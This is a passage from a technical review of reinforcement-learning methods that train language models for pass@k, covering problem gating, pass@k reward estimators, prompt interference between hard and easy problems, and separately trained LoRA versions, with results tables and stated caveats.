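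Early stopping recovered most of the loss without a new method. On the three larger tests, gating's pass@256 was 0 to 1.7 points higher than early stopping's. Each method had only one training run, and a second table in the paper gives the ungated model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench as 74.6% instead of 73.7%, so differences of about a point mean little. Gating's pass@1 lead of 0.8 to 1.6 points is equally uncertain.

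Early stopping used less training, whereas gating requires sampling answers to every problem before any can be skipped. A developer could therefore try early stopping first, as with SFT. Easy problems also seem to do the most damage, much as they were the first to hurt pass@256 in the Llama-3-8B experiments.

### Rewarding a set of answers

Gating changes which problems the model trains on. Developers can also use pass@N as the reward, as best-of-N-aware reinforcement learning does when the verifier is perfect. The gradient for each problem is then the pass@1 gradient times N(1 − p)^(N−1), the same factor gating uses for its weights.

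Training has to estimate this gradient from a few answers without knowing p. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) credited each answer with what it added to the set, which is the highest reward among all k answers minus the highest among the others. With right-or-wrong rewards, an answer gets credit only if it is the sole correct one. A group contains exactly one correct answer with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1), so the average update is exactly the gradient of pass@k. But most groups produce no update. At p = 0.5 and k = 8, only 3% contain exactly one correct answer.

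Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, get more from the same answers by drawing n of them, with n at least as large as k, and considering every possible group of k. An answer earns credit in each group that would fail without it. If c of the n answers are correct, each correct one gets the weight

C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

and wrong answers get zero. The numerator counts the ways to fill the rest of a group with wrong answers. The table shows the weights for eight sampled answers.

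| Correct answers among 8 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows Tang and colleagues' rule. With smaller k, the model also learns from groups with several correct answers, and the average update is still the exact gradient of pass@k. The method also works with graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests a program passes, if it uses the highest reward in each group instead of success or failure.

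Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with different values of k and tested them on MATH.

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 | 22.2% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| | k = 4 | 21.3% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| | k = 8 | 20.7% | 33.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| | Tang and colleagues' rule | 19.5% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 44.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 1 | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
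| | k = 4 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| | k = 8 | 48.6% | 56.3% | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| | Tang and colleagues' rule | 48.2% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 58.6% |

For each test budget up to 8, the best model was the one trained for that budget. Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by 5 to 6 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 2.5 points. The reported uncertainties are between 0.5 and 0.9 points, so the gains are clear and the losses are somewhat less clear. Ousherovitch and Tewari found a similar pattern with supervised training. Adding an entropy bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning helped less, with a pass@16 of 44.0% for Gemma and 58.2% for Llama.

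Walder and Karkhanis also report that gradually changing k during training can improve pass@k while keeping pass@1 strong, and that training on pass@k can get learning started on hard problem sets where ordinary training stalls. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) proposes another estimator, whose weights average zero, which is meant to make training more stable.

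### Is pass@k an objective or only a diagnostic?

In 2025, Yang Yu argued that developers should use pass@k to measure exploration but not as a training objective. According to *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, he reasoned that because the weight N(1 − p)^(N−1) is never negative, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 for any one prompt point in the same direction. Training on pass@k can therefore change the size of a step on that prompt but not its direction.

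This is correct for one prompt, but a model trains on many prompts with the same weights, and changing the length of each prompt's step changes the direction of the sum of the steps. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat et al.) shows that the two sums can point in largely opposite directions. Pass@k is therefore a different objective from pass@1, and Walder and Karkhanis's results show that training on it has different effects.

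Yu's objection is stronger for problems that the model almost never solves. The pass@k estimators above make better use of rare correct answers, but few groups of answers to such a problem include one, and the other groups give the estimators nothing to reinforce. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried Walder and Karkhanis's objective on a mixture of easy and hard problems, hoping that it would stop progress on the easy ones from making correct answers to the hard ones rarer. According to Barakat and colleagues, it did not fix this. *POPE* instead guides the model's exploration on hard problems.

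### When hard prompts harm easy ones

The same difference in direction leads to a second objection, which is that training on pass@k can lower pass@1. This training puts most of its weight on hard prompts, and what helps on those prompts can hurt on easy ones. Barakat and colleagues call this prompt interference and illustrate it with a toy model.

The model receives each prompt as two numbers, (1, −0.1) for an easy prompt and (1, 0.1) for a hard one. These inputs are almost the same, but the correct answer is A for the easy prompt and B for the hard one. The model multiplies the two numbers by its two weights, adds the results to get s, and answers B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Setting both weights to −2 reproduces the paper's figures. s is then −1.8 for the easy prompt and −2.2 for the hard one, so the model answers the easy prompt correctly 86% of the time and the hard one 10% of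 the time.

With N = 10, the pass@N weight is 3.9 for the hard prompt and about 0.0000002 for the easy one, so the hard prompt determines almost all of the update. The update raises the model's first weight, which makes B more likely on both prompts. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 5 and the calculated effect of the same step on pass@1.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | pass@1 | pass@10 |
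|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 85.8% | 10.0% | 47.9% | 82.5% |
| One step on pass@10 | 71.8% | 21.1% | 46.5% | 95.3% |
| One step on pass@1 | 86.8% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 81.2% |

The step on pass@10 lowers pass@1 by 1.4 points and raises pass@10 by nearly 13 points. The step on pass@1 improves the easy prompt but worsens the hard one, which lowers pass@10. Even training on pass@2 would lower pass@1 here if the step were small.

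For the general case, let a be the inner product of one prompt's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. It is negative if improving that prompt would lower average pass@1. The inner product of the full pass@k and pass@1 gradients is then the average over prompts of

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × a

If this average is negative, a small enough step on pass@k lowers pass@1. This can happen only if some prompts have a negative a, and it is more likely if those are the hard prompts, since they get the largest weights. If every prompt with a negative a is harder than all the others, a large enough k always makes the average negative.

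The toy prompts are an extreme case, so the team looked for the same conflict in a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They compared 86 MATH problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time with 464 that it solved more than 85% of the time. The hard problems had negative values of a, and weighting them for pass@k reversed the direction of the average update. But the test left out problems of medium difficulty and used only the last layer's gradients.

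A training experiment avoids both limitations. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 in five separate runs, each with 500 steps and 2,000 MATH problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The confidence intervals were about half a point either way, so chance doesn't explain either change. The two gradients began almost at right angles and pointed increasingly in opposite directions as training went on. But the team didn't train a matching model on pass@1, so it's unclear how much of the drop in pass@1 came from the objective and how much from further training of an already tuned model.

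In this experiment, the model's pass@1 fell by more than its pass@8 rose. A user who draws eight answers and can check them would still benefit, but one who sometimes needs a single reliable answer might not. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the weights on hard prompts or reducing them for prompts that conflict with the rest, but they have not tested either in full training.

### A separate set of weights for each answer

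Interference arises because every answer comes from the same weights. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) avoid some of it in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* by training k versions of a model together and drawing one answer from each. In the toy example, one version could always answer A and another always B, so one draw from each would solve both prompts.

Drawing from separate versions of the model also avoids repeating the same kind of solution. If a single model spreads its probability evenly over five kinds of solution, five independent draws include all five only 3.8% of the time, whereas one draw from each of five specialised versions could include all five every time.

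For the language models, each version is a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on one shared model. The team trains all the adapters with GRPO but credits only one correct answer per group, chosen at random if there are several. If m of the k answers are correct, the chosen one gets a weight of 1 − m/k. This gives the model more to learn from than Tang and colleagues' rule, which gives no credit when two or more answers are correct. For a single model, this rule amounts to maximising the sum of pass@j / j for j from 2 to k. Apart from the missing pass@1 term, these are the first terms of the series that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses to relate cross-entropy to pass@k.

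The team compared five versions with a single model that draws five answers and is trained with the same rule. The four tasks were making an equation from three digits, working out who is lying in a logic puzzle, completing a 4 × 4 Sudoku, and solving reworded GSM8K problems.

| Task | pass@1, single model | pass@1, five versions | pass@5, single model | pass@5, five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
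| Equations | 93.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 56.8% | 39.8% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Sudoku | 40.9% | 34.6% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Reworded GSM8K | 52.1% | 56.6% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

Pass@5 rose on all four tasks, by 2.6 to 6.1 points. Pass@1, which here is the average accuracy of the five versions, fell on three tasks, by as much as 61 points on equations. It did not fall on GSM8K, where the single model's training became unstable in two of three runs and the team used checkpoints from before the collapse.

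On Sudoku, the versions clearly specialised. When each gave its most likely answer, only 6% of the puzzles were solved by all five versions, while 44% were solved by exactly one. The gain doesn't come from extra weights, because a single adapter with five times the rank, and so as many trainable weights as the five versions together, stayed at 74.2%. Five adapters trained separately with the same total computation also did worse than the five trained together, but that comparison is less decisive because each separate adapter trained for only a fifth as many steps.

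When both methods used Tang and colleagues' rule, the advantage of five versions shrank from 6.1 to 2.5 points on Sudoku and from 2.6 to 1.9 on logic puzzles, so some of the benefit depends on how the team assigns credit. On Sudoku, the advantage was also smaller with eight versions (2.2 points) than with three or five (about 6).

Separate versions of the model reduce the conflict between prompts within any one set of weights, but they increase the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k on most of these tasks. They suit a user who will always draw the planned number of answers and has a reliable way to check them. The developer must choose that number before training, since each answer needs its own adapter.
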